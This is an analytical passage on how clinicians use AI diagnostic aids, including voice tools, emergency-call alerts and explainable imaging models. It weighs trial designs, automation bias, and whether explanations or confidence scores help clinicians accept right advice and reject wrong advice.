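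Each of the seven readings comes with its own rationale, but the card shows only one. Once "benign vocal fold lesions" has won the vote, the software goes through the readings, starting with the one that combines all three recordings, and displays the rationale from the first reading that voted for the winner. The doctor never sees the rationales from the two readings that favoured a precancerous or malignant lesion. Even if the combined reading had been one of those two, the software would have skipped it and shown her a reason for "benign".

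The clinician sees the vote count, so she knows the readings disagreed. But the rationales she doesn't see might be more useful to her than the one she does. If one of them favoured cancer and mentioned a harsh, strained quality in the second vowel, she could have gone back and listened for it had she been shown that rationale.

A developer could easily test whether the displayed rationale reflects what the model used. If the rationale cites years of heavy voice use, the developer could rerun the model without the teacher's occupation and voice use and see whether the votes change. The software already accepts patients with missing information. If the rationale cites shimmer, the developer could leave out shimmer, though the model may still detect the same irregularity in the recording. To test whether the rationale influences the category at all, the developer could replace it with one for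 a different disorder before the model outputs a category. Hou and colleagues reported none of these tests.

The rationale is therefore mainly useful to the doctor for finding errors. If it describes breathiness she doesn't hear, or an occupation the teacher has never had, she has found a fault in the input or the output and should discount the suggestion. She learns very little from an accurate rationale, because the same facts would be true of a teacher with an early cancer. The match between the rationale and the category isn't further evidence, because the software selects text to match the category even when the category is wrong.

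## Whether clinicians diagnose better with a voice tool than without one

Nobody knows whether the rationale on the Beijing card is faithful, but a clinic can still measure whether the card helps its doctors by comparing the diagnoses they reach with and without it. Hou and colleagues did this with their 32 clinicians, and note that earlier evaluations of voice AI had mostly tested the software alone. The nearest thing to a randomised trial in real use comes from Copenhagen, where software monitored emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest.

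### Why an accurate tool may not help

Research on voice tools often compares the software with people. NeuroNews' *AI tool outperforms human emergency call handlers in identifying stroke* reports that, on calls from 2021, the software detected 63% of strokes and the call handlers detected 52.7%. The software's alarms were also correct more often (24.9%, against 17.1% for the call handlers).

The researchers ran the software on recorded calls, so the call handlers never saw its output. Handlers who had the software might not detect 63% of strokes, because they could ignore its output or follow it when it was wrong.

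Even a doctor who uses a tool perfectly gains nothing from it if it makes the same mistakes she does. Suppose each diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly. If they are right about the same 70, the tool can't correct any of her errors. If the tool is instead right about all 30 patients she got wrong and 40 of the others, at least one of them is right about every patient, even though the tool's accuracy is still 70%.

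She also has to choose the right answer when they disagree. The number of correct diagnoses changes by:

(cases where she is wrong and the tool is right) × (share she corrects) − (cases where she is right and the tool is wrong) × (share she spoils)

Researchers have to give clinicians the tool and record what they do, because testing the software alone measures none of these four quantities.

### Designs for testing clinicians with a tool

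In the simplest design, sequential review, a clinician gives an answer without the tool, sees the tool's output, and then keeps or changes the answer. Each clinician serves as their own comparison, and the researchers can see which answers the tool improved or made worse. But the clinician also gets a second look at the case, and people sometimes correct a mistake just by looking again. They may also cling to their first answer because they have already committed to it.

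In a crossover study, each clinician assesses some cases with the tool and others without it, then swaps after a break. Half of the clinicians start with the tool and half without, so practice and memory should affect both conditions about equally. The remaining problem is that clinicians can learn from the tool, so a doctor who has seen 50 of its cards may listen differently when later working without them.

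A randomised trial assigns the tool to patients, clinicians or clinics at random. If there are enough of them, the groups should differ only in whether they had the tool. Randomising patients is easiest, but the same doctor then treats patients in both groups and can apply lessons from one group to the other. Randomising whole clinics avoids much of this but requires a larger and slower trial.

Researchers can count correct diagnoses with any of these designs, but they have to follow patients to learn whether they were treated sooner or lived longer. A better diagnosis doesn't guarantee either. If the hoarse teacher's doctor changes her guess from "functional dysphonia" to "benign lesion", that counts as an improvement in a reader study, but the teacher may still have the same examination on the same day.

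### How the Beijing clinicians used the card

Hou and colleagues chose sequential review and recruited 32 clinicians, 14 of whom worked outside Beijing. They were six postgraduate trainees, ten residents or junior physicians, ten attending or intermediate physicians and six chief physicians. Each clinician assessed 25 people drawn at random from the 195 in the held-out test, for a total of 800 assessments.

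In the second round, one to two weeks later, the clinicians assessed the same people in a new order and saw their own earlier answers as well as the card.

Accuracy rose from 49.8% (398 of 800 assessments) to 56.8% (454 of 800), an improvement of 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 13.5). The interval is this wide partly because the assessments covered only 192 people, so several clinicians often judged the same patient.

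The improvement is what remained after the clinicians had corrected some answers and spoiled others:

| Clinician's answer | Card right | Card wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 281 | 74 | 355 |
| Wrong before, right after | 94 | 5 | 99 |
| Right before, wrong after | 15 | 28 | 43 |
| Wrong before and after | 146 | 157 | 303 |
| All assessments | 536 | 264 | 800 |

The clinicians' accuracy rose by 14.7 points (from 55.2% to 70.0%) when the card was right and fell by 8.7 points (from 38.6% to 29.9%) when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy improved because the card was right about twice as often as it was wrong.

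They could have done much better with the same card:

| Use of the card | Correct assessments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 398 | 49.8% |
| What the clinicians did | 454 | 56.8% |
| Always follow it | 536 | 67.0% |
| Always pick whichever of the two is right | 638 | 79.8% |

The last row adds the 102 assessments in which only the clinician was right to the 536 in which the card was right. Nobody could achieve this result in practice, because it requires already knowing the right answer, but it shows how much useful information the clinicians and the card together provided.

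Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians rejecting correct advice. In 146 assessments, the card showed the right category and the clinician was wrong both before and after seeing it. In only 28 did a clinician abandon a right answer after seeing a wrong card. A department that worried only about doctors trusting the software too much would miss the more common error in these assessments.

The card did not help clinicians recognise healthy controls, even though it showed "healthy" in all 77 assessments of these people. Clinicians judged the person healthy in 48 of those assessments without the card and in 47 with it. They also called hoarse patients healthy in 100 assessments before seeing the card, and still did so in 57 afterwards, although the card never showed "healthy" for any of those patients. Perhaps some clinicians were reluctant to let software decide whether a person was ill.

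### Could they tell when the card was right?

The Beijing clinicians showed little sign of appropriate reliance. Among the 429 disagreements, they adopted the card's category 39.2% of the time when it was right (94 of 240) and 30.2% of the time when it was wrong (57 of 189). After correcting for multiple comparisons, Hou and colleagues found no robust evidence that the clinicians were more likely to adopt correct categories than incorrect ones.

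The counts become more informative once the 189 wrong cards are divided according to whether the clinician's own answer was right:

| Clinician's first answer | Card | Disagreements | Adopted the card's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 94 (39.2%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 87 | 33 (37.9%) |
| Right | Wrong | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

Clinicians whose first answer was wrong adopted the card's category at almost the same rate whether it was right or wrong. Those whose first answer was right gave it up less often. So the clinicians may have had some sense of when their own answer was right, but they seem to have had almost no sense of when the card's was. The groups were small, and the difference between 23.5% and 37.9% could be partly chance.

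The clinicians did not benefit noticeably more from the card when the readings agreed more closely, although the vote count on it might have helped them decide when to follow it.

### How poor could the model become before the card did harm?

If the clinicians gain only because the model is usually right, there must be some accuracy below which the card makes them worse. Call the model's accuracy p, and assume that the clinicians go on reacting as they did in the study. The change in their accuracy, in percentage points, is then:

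14.7 × p − 8.7 × (1 − p)

At the study's accuracy, p = 0.67, this gives the observed gain of 7.0 points. The gain falls to 3.0 points at p = 0.50 and to zero at p = 8.7 / (14.7 + 8.7) = 0.37. The card would therefore do more harm than good if the model's accuracy fell below about 37%.

That accuracy is low, only slightly above the 31% a program would get by always choosing the most common category. The estimate is also uncertain, because the confidence interval for the 8.7-point loss runs from 1.2 to 18.6 points, which gives a break-even accuracy anywhere from about 8% to 56%. A hospital where the model did much worse than in Beijing could therefore be closer to break-even than the 37% estimate implies.

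Clinicians' reactions to the card would probably change too. If they learned that it was often wrong, they might stop following it and so avoid its errors. In a laryngology clinic they would soon find out, because they would see the patient's larynx, but a family doctor who refers the patient elsewhere may never hear what the specialist found.

The calculation also treats every mistake as equally serious. Confusing a polyp with a functional disorder counts the same as missing a cancer, so a tool could pass the break-even point and still be dangerous.

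### What happened with the dangerous lesions

The clinicians improved most at recognising precancerous or malignant lesions. In 128 assessments of people with such a lesion, they recognised it 69 times without the card (a sensitivity of 53.9%) and 96 times with it (75.0%).

These 27 extra detections make up almost half of the study's net gain of 56 correct answers, although only 16% of the assessments were of people with these lesions. The clinicians' sensitivity for benign lesions, the most common category, rose only slightly, from 54.5% to 56.1%.

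False suspicions also increased. Clinicians wrongly suspected a dangerous lesion in 80 of the 672 assessments of people without one, up from 63, which lowered specificity from 90.6% to 88.1%. Accepting 17 more false suspicions to gain 27 more detections seems worthwhile if each suspicion only brings forward an examination that the patient needs anyway.

Only 34 people in the reader study had a dangerous lesion, so a few unusual voices could have changed the result considerably. Sensitivity rose by 21.1 points, with a confidence interval of 4.3 to 42.0. The study also took place at a specialist centre, where such lesions are common. A clinician who expects to find a dangerous lesion in one patient in six may respond to the card differently from a family doctor who sees one every few years.

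The card's category alone identified 74.3% of the lesions in the held-out test, close to what the clinicians achieved with its help. Also showing clinicians the more sensitive malignancy alert might raise their sensitivity. But the alert would give them more false alarms than the category does, and they might start to ignore it. Hou and colleagues have not tested which would happen.

### Did junior doctors gain more?

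Trainees seemed to benefit most from the card. Their accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for chief physicians. Each group had only six people, so the gains amount to about 20 more correct answers for trainees and five more for chief physicians in each group's 150 assessments.

The difference nearly disappears in larger groups. The 16 less experienced clinicians improved by 8.0 points and the 16 more experienced ones by 6.0. Hou and colleagues compared the two improvements and found an odds ratio of 0.90, where 1 means no difference. The confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 1.42, so it's unclear from this study which group gained more.

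When trainees disagreed with the card, they switched to its answer 67.4% of the time, compared with 9.2% for chief physicians. This difference may reflect experience, or just the habits of these 12 people. Hou and colleagues found no clear evidence of a difference between professional levels after adjusting for multiple comparisons.

If the pattern is real, trainees at a teaching hospital would gain most from a good model and be harmed most by a bad one, because they follow its recommendations. A department might see a large benefit among its trainees one year and lose it the next if a new microphone made the model less accurate.

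### Was it the card or the second look?

Every clinician saw the card in the second round, so the study can't separate the effect of the card from the effect of a second look.

A second look alone seems unlikely to have produced the gain. When the clinician was right and the card agreed, the clinician still switched to a wrong answer 5.1% of the time (15 of 296). When both were wrong, the clinician switched to the right answer 3.1% of the time (5 of 162). At those rates, all 800 assessments would have produced about 12 corrections and 20 new errors, a small net loss, whereas the clinicians had a net gain of 56 correct answers.

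This isn't a substitute for a control group. A clinician who sees a card that matches her diagnosis has less reason to reconsider, and one who sees a wrong card may be distracted from the right answer. The 3.1% also comes from people whom the model misclassified, whose voices may have been harder to diagnose. But looking again would have to help much more than these rates suggest to account for the whole improvement.

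The design could also have made the card appear less helpful than it is. In the second round, the clinicians saw their own earlier answer, and some may have been reluctant to change it. Clinicians who saw the card before making up their minds might follow it more often, which would prevent more mistakes but also cause more. Hou and colleagues had clinicians answer without the card first because they intend it as a check on a first impression, so the results apply to that use.

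It is also unclear how large the benefit would be in another hospital, because all the patients came from one voice centre. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the card changed any referral or examination. They produced the model's answers in advance on powerful servers, so they can't say how long a doctor would have to wait for an answer during an appointment.

### The Copenhagen trial

Few people survive a cardiac arrest unless someone starts chest compressions within minutes. The dispatcher who answers the emergency call has to recognise the arrest from the description of a caller who may be confused or mistaken, then give instructions over the phone. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, a review by Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024), reports that the obstacle studies mention most often is gasping, which both callers and dispatchers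 can mistake for normal breathing.

In an earlier study of recorded calls, software recognised more cardiac arrests than Copenhagen's dispatchers had. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) then tested whether the software would help the dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics. The software recalculated the probability of an arrest every second of the call. When that probability passed a threshold, the software was randomly assigned either to show an alert on the dispatcher's screen or only to record the time.

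The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The emergency service received 226,130 calls, but the server was too small for the work, and the software processed only 169,049 of them. It flagged 5,847, of which 5,242 were eligible for randomisation. Most of these turned out not to be cardiac arrests. After removing them and other calls that could not test the alert, such as those in which someone had already started compressions, the researchers compared 654 confirmed arrests:

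| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The alert usually came before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, but showing it saved little time. Dispatchers took 20 seconds to recognise an arrest after an alert they could see, compared with 22 seconds when the alert was hidden from them.

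The software performed as well as it had on recorded calls. It detected 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests among the calls it processed, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. In 22 calls in the alert group, the software displayed a warning of an arrest, but the dispatcher still did not recognise it.

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say that in hindsight they should have trained the dispatchers more. They also point out that the same dispatchers handled both groups of calls. Dispatchers might have learned from earlier alerts to recognise arrests better without one, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

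The dispatchers also had good reason to be sceptical. In the group that saw the alerts, 2,122 of the 2,581 randomised calls (82.2%) were false alarms. If the alerts did raise recognition by 2.6 percentage points, dispatchers would have recognised about eight more arrests among 318, while receiving more than 2,000 false alarms. Following every alert in both groups would have sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, increasing the total by 2.7%. That increase might be acceptable if it meant recognising the 54 arrests that dispatchers missed across the two groups, but a dispatcher handling a single call knows only that the alert is probably wrong.

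The alerts may still have helped, because the trial could have missed a benefit smaller than the 10-point improvement Blomberg and colleagues had planned it around. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 2 points worse to 7 points better with alerts. Dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the comparison, so even perfect recognition would have improved the figure by only 9.5 points. The comparison included only arrests that the software had flagged, and these seem to have been easier for people to recognise too.

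The Copenhagen software also differs from the voice tools that would diagnose the teacher. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes how it turned the call into text, classified the words, and gave no reason for its alerts. The person speaking was usually a relative or bystander, not the patient. The trial therefore did not test whether jitter or an embedding can help a doctor. It does show that software can detect more cases in real calls than the people using it and still make no clear difference to what they do.

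### Live call analysis since Copenhagen

Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 and found 62 studies of how dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest over the phone. Only the Copenhagen trial was randomised.

Other researchers are trying to fill the gap. The Heart Foundation in Australia describes a randomised trial in Victoria in which an AI tool alerts call-takers to a likely cardiac arrest. The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?* describes a planned study in several Canadian call centres. Call-takers will work as usual during some periods, and during others they will also see the AI's estimate of how likely an arrest is and the reasons for it. Alternating whole periods keeps call-takers from switching between working with and without the tool from one call to the next, though anything they learn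 from it could still affect how they work in later periods without it.

The Canadian researchers will measure whether bystanders start compressions and whether patients survive, as well as how often call-takers recognise an arrest. Christian Vaillancourt, who leads the study, says early testing suggests the approach could improve survival by about five per cent. The Copenhagen software had also done well in early testing, so these early results justify running the study but not yet buying the tool.

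Some services have started using voice tools without waiting for trials. The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls* (2026) reports that software from the Danish company Corti analyses the city's emergency medical calls and prompts dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse-staffed call centre in Texas instead of dispatching an ambulance right away. GeekWire reports that the live prompts began in December 2023 and that the fire department's medical director credited them with an increase in calls sent to the nurses.

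That increase shows, at most, that the prompts changed what dispatchers did, not that dispatchers chose the right callers to divert. Testing that would require following the diverted patients to count how many needed an ambulance after all, then comparing them with similar callers whom dispatchers handled without prompts.

### Assistants that work from words

Better evidence of an improvement comes from tools that listen to a consultation and suggest diagnoses from what the patient and doctor say. These tools don't analyse the sound of the voice, but doctors still have to decide what to do with their suggestions.

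*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant that transcribes a consultation and displays possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by another AI model, which used 40 deliberately difficult cases. The study randomized whether the doctor saw the assistant. At the end of each consultation, the doctor named up to three diagnoses.

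The doctors' diagnoses included the correct one in 78 of 120 consultations without the assistant (65%) and in 105 of 140 with it (75%). After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, the improvement was 12.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 22.6. The doctors' first choice was correct in 50.8% of consultations without the assistant and 56.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took 35 seconds longer on average, an increase of about 11%.

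The assistant also ran in the background when the doctor couldn't see it, and voice studies could usefully do the same. When its leading suggestions were wrong, doctors who could see them gave a matching wrong diagnosis first in 56.9% of consultations (29 of 51). Doctors who couldn't see them did so in 40.4% (19 of 47), because the same cases misled both the doctor and the software. The difference of 16.5 points is therefore a fairer estimate than 56.9% of how often the assistant misled doctors, and it was not statistically significant.

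The doctors in both groups had to work without reference books, internet searches or colleagues. A doctor in an ordinary practice has all of these, so the assistant would probably add less there. Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, is one of the study's listed affiliations, but the adjudicators who marked the diagnoses did not know which consultations had used the assistant.

The assistant appeared to help a lot with the hardest quarter of cases (43.9 points) and to do slight harm with the easiest (7.7 points). This pattern would matter to anyone deciding when to use such a tool, but the method exaggerates it. Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how badly doctors had done without the assistant, based on only about three consultations per case. If three doctors did badly on a case by chance, the next ones would probably do better with or without the assistant.

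In an older trial, published in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave doctors written cases and let some of them use GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. According to Cusacovich and colleagues, access to the model did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, even though the model did well on its own. A later trial of GPT-4 in patient care tasks found a modest improvement. More recent work suggests that training doctors to use such models, or giving doctors a set way of working with them, may help more than access alone.

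The models in these trials are out of date, and a newer one would probably give better advice, but that would not remove the problem seen in Copenhagen and Beijing. The Beijing clinicians would have gained more from following the card they already had than from most upgrades, but they could not know when to follow it.

### What a trial of the Beijing card would need

Hou and colleagues call for a randomised study in several centres, in which one group of clinicians reviews the cases a second time without the card. This would show how much of the 7.0-point gain came from the second review. Adding a group that sees both the card and the malignancy alert would test the alert, which is the output most relevant to cancer.

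If the aim is to diagnose cancer sooner, the trial should also count the days between a patient's first visit and the laryngoscopy or biopsy. That requires many more patients, because most hoarse people don't have a dangerous lesion. To include 100 patients with such a lesion, a specialist centre where 17.9% of patients have one would need to enrol about 560. General practices would need to enrol about 5,000 if the figure there were 2%.

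The trial would also have to record how long everyone with a dangerous lesion waits, including patients the alert does not flag. If the alert moves a man with a harmless polyp to the front of the queue, someone else waits longer, and that person may have a cancer the software missed. Counting only the patients with an alert would leave out that delay and make the tool look better than it is.

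## Whether explanations help clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice

Every card in the Beijing study came with a written rationale, and the clinicians still had little sense of when to follow the advice. Nobody saw a card without a rationale, so the study can't show whether the clinicians would have done better or worse with only a category and a vote count. To find out, researchers have to give some clinicians the advice alone and others the advice with its explanation, and some of the advice has to be wrong.

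Voice research offers little evidence on whether explanations help clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Most of the evidence comes from studies of X-rays, skin lesions, eardrums and written cases, and it shows less benefit than the demand for explanations would suggest.

### What would count as help

Suppose a clinician and a voice tool disagree about 100 patients. The tool is right about 60, the clinician is right about 30, and neither is right about the other 10. Without an explanation, she accepts the tool's answer 40% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She corrects 24 of her mistakes and replaces 12 of her right answers with wrong ones, a net gain of 12 correct diagnoses.

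Suppose the clinician then sees one of two explanations. With the first, she accepts 60% of the tool's answers, whether they are right or wrong. With the second, she accepts 60% of its right answers but only 20% of its wrong ones. The last column repeats the calculation for a hospital where the tool is right for only 30 of the 100 patients and she is right for 60.

| She accepts | Net gain where the tool is usually right | Net gain where she is usually right |
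|---|---|---|
| 40% of right advice, 40% of wrong advice | +12 | −12 |
| 60% of right advice, 60% of wrong advice | +18 | −18 |
| 60% of right advice, 20% of wrong advice | +30 | +6 |

The explanation in the second row makes her more likely to accept the tool's advice, whether or not the advice is right. This raises her accuracy at the first hospital, where the tool is good, but lowers it at the second. Only the explanation in the third row raises her accuracy at both hospitals.

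An explanation helps a clinician judge advice if it raises her acceptance of right advice more than her acceptance of wrong advice. Overall accuracy alone can't show this. Reported trust is even weaker evidence, because a clinician who accepts more advice, whether right or wrong, will probably say she trusts the tool more. Yet Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance.

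### A small experiment with speech

*A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech* (Feng, 2024) was apparently the first study of health professionals using a speech model with explanations for diagnosis. The model learned to recognise vowels, then to detect signs of depression in groups of 21 utterances. Ten graduate students, mostly in psychology, each judged four interview clips. Three students heard the clips and read subtitles. Another three also saw the model's estimated probability of depression. The remaining four saw all of this, plus how much each utterance had contributed to the estimate and a spectrogram with a heat map marking the influential areas.

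In the final questionnaire, the students with the full explanations reported more trust in the system than those who saw only the probability, but they also found it more complex and less consistent. When the students rated their trust right after each clip, however, those who saw only the probability gave the higher ratings. With three people in one group and four in the other, either difference could come from one unusual student. Feng ran no significance tests for this reason and was recruiting more participants.

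The study also can't show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice, because none of the model's advice was wrong. Its output agreed with a depression questionnaire for all four speakers, who had scored 3, 7, 12 and 16. In ordinary use the model would be wrong fairly often, since its F1 score, averaged over people with and without depression, was 0.65.

One student's comment shows how hard it would be to judge such a model by its explanation. She noticed that the estimated probability of depression was 0.65 while a speaker was talking about something positive. The model analyses the sound of vowels, not the meaning of words, and a depressed person can talk about a nice holiday in a flat voice. The estimate could therefore be correct, though a clinician might reasonably discount it as an error. The clips also came from DAIC-WOZ, the dataset in which another model detected depression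 as well from the silences as from the full recordings. A student who replayed the highlighted utterance could not have told whether the model had responded to the speaker's voice or to the background sound of the room.

The students had the most trouble with the spectrogram. One said that she understood the definition but would need more practice before she could learn anything from the picture. Several wanted to use the system to supplement the usual diagnostic criteria, and one said she would still have to confirm the diagnosis against those criteria whatever probability the system gave. This is sensible, but they were only describing what they would do, and larger experiments suggest that people follow wrong advice more than they expect to.

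### When the explanation gives the fault away

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, used chest X-rays to run the test that the speech study lacked. Their 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. After two cases without AI, they saw three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

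The researchers made the fault easy to find. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for the biased models highlighted information irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Anyone who noticed this had a good reason to ignore the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. Their accuracy then changed as follows, in percentage points:

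| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the points lost because of the biased model, and the confidence interval, from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, includes no effect. The extra gain with the ordinary model was also small. At best, the heat maps helped a little with both models, and most of the loss caused by the biased model remained.

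Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it. Participants may have ignored the heat maps, not known how to read them, or found a medical meaning in whatever the maps highlighted, but the study doesn't show which. The participants were fairly young (half were 34 or under) and answered an online survey. Radiologists might have read the maps better.

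This result weakens the hope that clinicians will reject advice when a faithful explanation shows that it rests on the wrong evidence. A neurologist might follow a dementia tool's advice even if its heat map highlighted the gaps between words. Doctors are probably less likely to notice such a fault in a spectrogram than in an X-ray, because most have spent years looking at X-rays and few have ever read a spectrogram. A developer who runs the silence test can find the fault before anyone uses the tool, without depending on each doctor to notice it.

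### Explanations that seemed to help

Heat maps leave clinicians to guess which features of the highlighted area affected the model's output. Explanations in the terms of a clinician's own speciality require less guesswork, and they have the most favourable evidence for helping clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that distinguishes melanomas from moles. The system learned from images on which dermatologists had marked the features they use for diagnosis, so it can name a feature and show where it is. Adding explanations to the advice increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. But more confidence is harmful when a diagnosis is wrong, and neither increase shows that the dermatologists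 became better at judging the advice.

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find better diagnoses with explanations. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the system's diagnosis alone and then with its explanations added. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

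The gain is less than half an image per dermatologist. The round with explanations always came second, on the same images, so part of the improvement may come from looking again. The system's own balanced accuracy was 86.5% on images from the same source as its training data, higher than the dermatologists' in either round. If it did about as well on the study images, they could have improved by agreeing with it more often, like the clinician in the second row of the table. We would need to know how often they accepted its right and wrong diagnoses in each round to tell whether they got better at distinguishing the two or just agreed more often.

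Eye-tracking in the same study shows that the dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when they disagreed with the system or when the lesion was complex. So disagreement made them work harder, as a department would want, but the extra effort doesn't guarantee the right answer.

Other image studies have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations did improve accuracy, but all of the advice was correct, so an explanation that made people accept any advice would also have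 improved accuracy.

No voice tool has been tested in an experiment like the melanoma ones, but the same design could work for voice tools. A tool might report breathiness in the second vowel and play that vowel, or report imprecise consonants and play the words in which it detected them. A speech-language pathologist already uses these terms, so she could listen and confirm or dispute the finding. Her judgment would be less reliable than the dermatologist's, because trained listeners agree only moderately on how breathy or rough a voice is. If she hears no breathiness, the tool may be wrong, or she may rate voices more leniently than the people who labelled its training data.

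### Advice with a number attached

Many tools show a percentage instead of a reason. The percentage can help a clinician decide when to follow the tool if it tends to be lower when the tool is wrong and she pays attention to it.

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested how much influence such numbers have. They showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums and asked them to decide whether each ear was normal, acutely infected or filled with fluid without acute infection. The participants then saw the same images in a new order, with a percentage for each diagnosis that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had invented the percentages, giving the highest one to the right diagnosis for 18 images and to a wrong diagnosis for three.

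When the invented advice was right, accuracy rose from 67% to 83%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. The individual judgements show how the participants responded:

| First answer | Advice | Judgements | Change in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,530 | 784 became right (51%) |
| Right | Wrong | 322 | 174 became wrong (54%) |
| Right | Right | 3,132 | 284 became wrong (9%) |
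| Wrong | Wrong | 455 | 44 became right (10%) |

The last two rows show roughly how often participants changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice, about one time in ten. The rates in the first two rows are far higher. Participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice about as readily as they gave up a wrong answer for right advice, so as a group they showed no ability to tell right advice from wrong. This is automation bias, and percentages on a screen were enough to produce it without a persuasive explanation.

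On the three images with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of clinical work and from 35% to 17% among students, so experience gave little protection. But there were only three such images, and they were hard even without the advice. People may be more likely to keep a right answer when the case is easy. Overall, the advice still helped, because it was right for 86% of the images.

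In that experiment, the percentages did not indicate when the advice was wrong. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used a real model and looked at what happened when its confidence varied. Their 28 participants, mostly radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They worked through ten images without advice, ten with the model's classification, ten with its probabilities as well, and two further sets that also marked the tumour's apparent location. The model was right about 81% of the time.

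When the model's confidence was below 90%, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they had seen no confidence score. This apparent caution would count as better judgement only if most of the advice they didn't agree with was wrong, and low-confidence advice can still be right. Images that produce low confidence scores are also often hard for people, so participants might have taken longer over them even without seeing a score.

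The study's abstract reports that high confidence substantially increased trust, but in the analysis the increase was small and not statistically significant. Rezaeian and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points when confidence was high, and they suggest overreliance as the cause. This is weak evidence that high confidence reduces accuracy, because low confidence produced a larger fall that was not significant, and all participants saw the conditions in the same order.

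Adding the location of the tumour didn't make the task significantly less demanding, and it made participants more stressed the first time they saw it, even though they were specialists reading the kind of image they know best.

The value of a number displayed by a voice tool depends first on whether it means what it appears to mean. Neither Kintsugi Voice's depression score nor the Beijing card's vote count is a calibrated probability. A well-calibrated percentage would at least deserve clinicians' attention, but the eardrum experiment shows that a poor one would influence them too.

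### Can training or a warning protect clinicians?

If doctors follow wrong advice because they don't understand AI, teaching them about it should help. Clinicians seem to agree. In interviews for *Clinicians’ voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2026), training on AI emerged as crucial to its success in healthcare.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Reading the recommendations was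 optional, but about 70% of the participants read them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians whose recommendations included errors. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. The errors affected only three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the group that received errors must have been about 29 points less accurate on the affected cases.

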